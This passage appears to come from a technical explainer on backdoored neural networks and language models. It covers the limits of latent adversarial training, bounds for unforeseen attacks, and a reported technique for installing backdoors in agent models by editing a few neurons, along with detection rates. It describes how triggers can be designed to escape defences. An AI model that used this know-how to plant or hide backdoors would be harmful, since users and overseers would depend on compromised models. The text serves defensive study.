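The result in the last row also means that no efficient form of LAT can repair every possible network. Suppose an efficient training method always restored the original answer on the trigger and left other answers unchanged. A defender could apply it to a suspicious model and compare the model's answers on the given input before and after training. A changed answer would reveal that the input is the trigger, so the defender would win a game that, by the theorem, no efficient defender can win. This argument covers neural networks because a large enough one can imitate any of these circuits.

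However, the proof uses a very unusual function. The original $f$ gives random-looking answers that nobody could efficiently learn from examples. The attacker also obfuscates both $f$ and $f^*$, rewriting them so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten forms of two programs that behave the same. This resembles the encrypted computation that worried Jermyn. We don't know whether the theorem in the first row of the table applies to language models, even though they learn from examples. It requires an algorithm that can learn every function in the class from any distribution of inputs, and nobody has proved that one exists for large neural networks.

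### A bound for unforeseen attacks

An honestly trained model can still fail under a new kind of attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derive a limit on how much worse it can do. Let $S(x)$ be the altered inputs that the training attack may use and $T(x)$ a larger set available to the real attacker. With the network again divided into a feature extractor $f$ and a head $g$, they define the variation of the features as

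$$V(f, T) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,\, x_2 \in T(x)} \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2.$$

This is the greatest distance between the features of two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses under the two attacks, then

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, V(f, T),$$

where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how quickly the loss and the head's output can change. The reason is simple. The most damaging inputs in $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so on average their features differ by no more than the variation, which limits the difference in loss. If $\rho$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 2 and the variation is 0.1, the new attack can raise the loss by at most 0.2. If the variation is 5, the bound is 10, which is too loose to be useful.

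The variation over $T$ must be small, but a defender who doesn't know $T$ can measure only the variation over $S$. Suppose the training attack can change one pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the real attacker can also change a second pixel by that amount. A feature equal to ten times the second pixel varies by 0 over $S$ and by 2 over $T$, so training against changes to the first pixel would never reveal the problem.

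Reducing the variation over $S$ guarantees protection only if it also limits the variation over $T$ for every feature extractor the model might learn. Dai and colleagues call a rule relating the two variations an expansion function. They prove that one exists for certain linear feature extractors when both attacks have norm bounds. In general, none exists when $S$ contains only the unaltered input, because the variation over $S$ is then always zero. They don't know whether one exists for neural networks. In 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models, variation under one norm-bounded attack did limit variation under another, but this result is not evidence about attacks of a completely different kind.

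Adding a penalty on $V(f, S)$ to adversarial training can still help. In one ResNet-18 model, it raised accuracy under a combination of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, though clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. Dai and colleagues warn that their bound can be loose and may predict actual losses poorly.

LAT trains the head to tolerate shifts in the features instead of directly reducing how much the features vary, and no finite tolerance covers every shift a new attack might cause.

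### Triggers outside the perturbation bound

Even perfect robustness within the perturbation bound $\epsilon$ would guarantee nothing about a trigger that moves the activations further. Suppose one model gives the right answer whenever its activations are within $\epsilon$ of those of some clean input, and a second model has a head that gives the same answers within that distance but the attacker's answer everywhere else. The two models have the same worst-case loss under LAT, so neither training nor testing at this bound can distinguish them. But a trigger that puts the activations $1.01\epsilon$ from the nearest clean activations sets off the backdoor in the second model.

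Real networks usually change their answers more gradually, which extends the protection slightly. If the correct answer leads by at least $m$ at the edge of the permitted region, and a unit change in the activations can reduce this lead by at most $K$, the model is safe up to a distance of $\epsilon + m/K$. With $m = 0.5$ and $K = 10$, the extra distance is 0.05. A defender would have to prove the bound $K$, and for a deep network the smallest provable bound may be so large that the extra distance is negligible.

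A larger $\epsilon$ covers more triggers, but the backdoor in random Fourier features shows why increasing it cannot always work. In a network with $n$ hidden units, the average squared activation is about ½, so the activation vector $h$ has a length of about $\sqrt{n/2}$. The trigger reverses every sign in $h$, which moves it by twice that length, or about $\sqrt{2n}$. The activations of two unrelated inputs are only about $\sqrt{n}$ apart. With 10,000 units, these distances are about 141 and 100. A bound large enough to include the trigger would also include the activations of most other inputs. Many of those inputs should have the opposite label, so no model could answer correctly throughout the region.

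Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that averaging a model's answers over copies of an input with random noise added protects against changes much smaller than the noise, and that accuracy remains good if the true labels vary smoothly. More noise protects against larger changes but reduces accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input by more than the averaging protects against. Similarly, an attacker who knows which $\epsilon$ developers normally use for LAT could design a trigger that moves the activations further than $\epsilon$.

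### Backdoors installed in a few neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker with access to a model's weights can install a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi et al., 2026), reports tests of the technique, called Lazarus, on three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, the edited models predicted an attacker's command, often with high reliability. They never did so in tests without the trigger, and an edited model scored close to the original on mathematics and agent tasks. The researchers measured predictions on recorded sessions rather than letting triggered agents act freely. Microsoft has not seen attackers using the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

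The edits leave unusual patterns in the weights. A detector without access to the original model caught 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a public repository. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be compromised. Other AI models also inspected the weights. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached no decision on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and mistook another 41% for clean ones.

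All the edited models in these tests came from the same family of attacks. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, whereas these backdoors change a few weights a lot. The comparison is useful only if the original is trustworthy, but an employee could tamper with a model before its release. A cryptographic signature on the weights can show who signed them and whether anyone has changed them since, but not whether they were safe when signed.

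No one appears to have tested LAT, BEEAR or any other latent method on these edits. The edited neurons are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs, so a latent adversary would have to activate them by perturbing an earlier layer far enough in the right direction. *Fine-Pruning* targets such neurons, but Zeng, Severi and colleagues note that low activity alone doesn't show that a given pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

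### Why ordinary backdoors may still be removable

The impossibility theorems show that certain backdoors defeat every efficient defence of a given kind, but not that typical backdoors do. An attacker needs to control the weights or the random numbers used in training to use these constructions. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages controls neither, and gradient descent determines how the model implements the backdoor.

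Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues themselves think that backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of them. Poisoned language models also show such traces, and Microsoft's trigger scanner relies on them. However, the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

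There is some evidence that backdoors can be removed as well as detected. After Min and colleagues repaired image classifiers using the real trigger, attempts to bring the backdoor back mostly failed. There is also no obvious reason why ordinary training would encrypt a harmful behaviour that a model learns without an attacker's help, although no theorem rules this out.

This reply does not provide a guarantee either. A poisoned backdoor that is removable in principle may still survive LAT if the defender chose the wrong layer or too small a bound. The reply is weakest for downloaded models, because an attacker who supplies the finished weights can add a signature check or build in redundancy against further training. The person who downloads the model usually doesn't know whether any backdoor in it came from crude poisoning or a more sophisticated attack.
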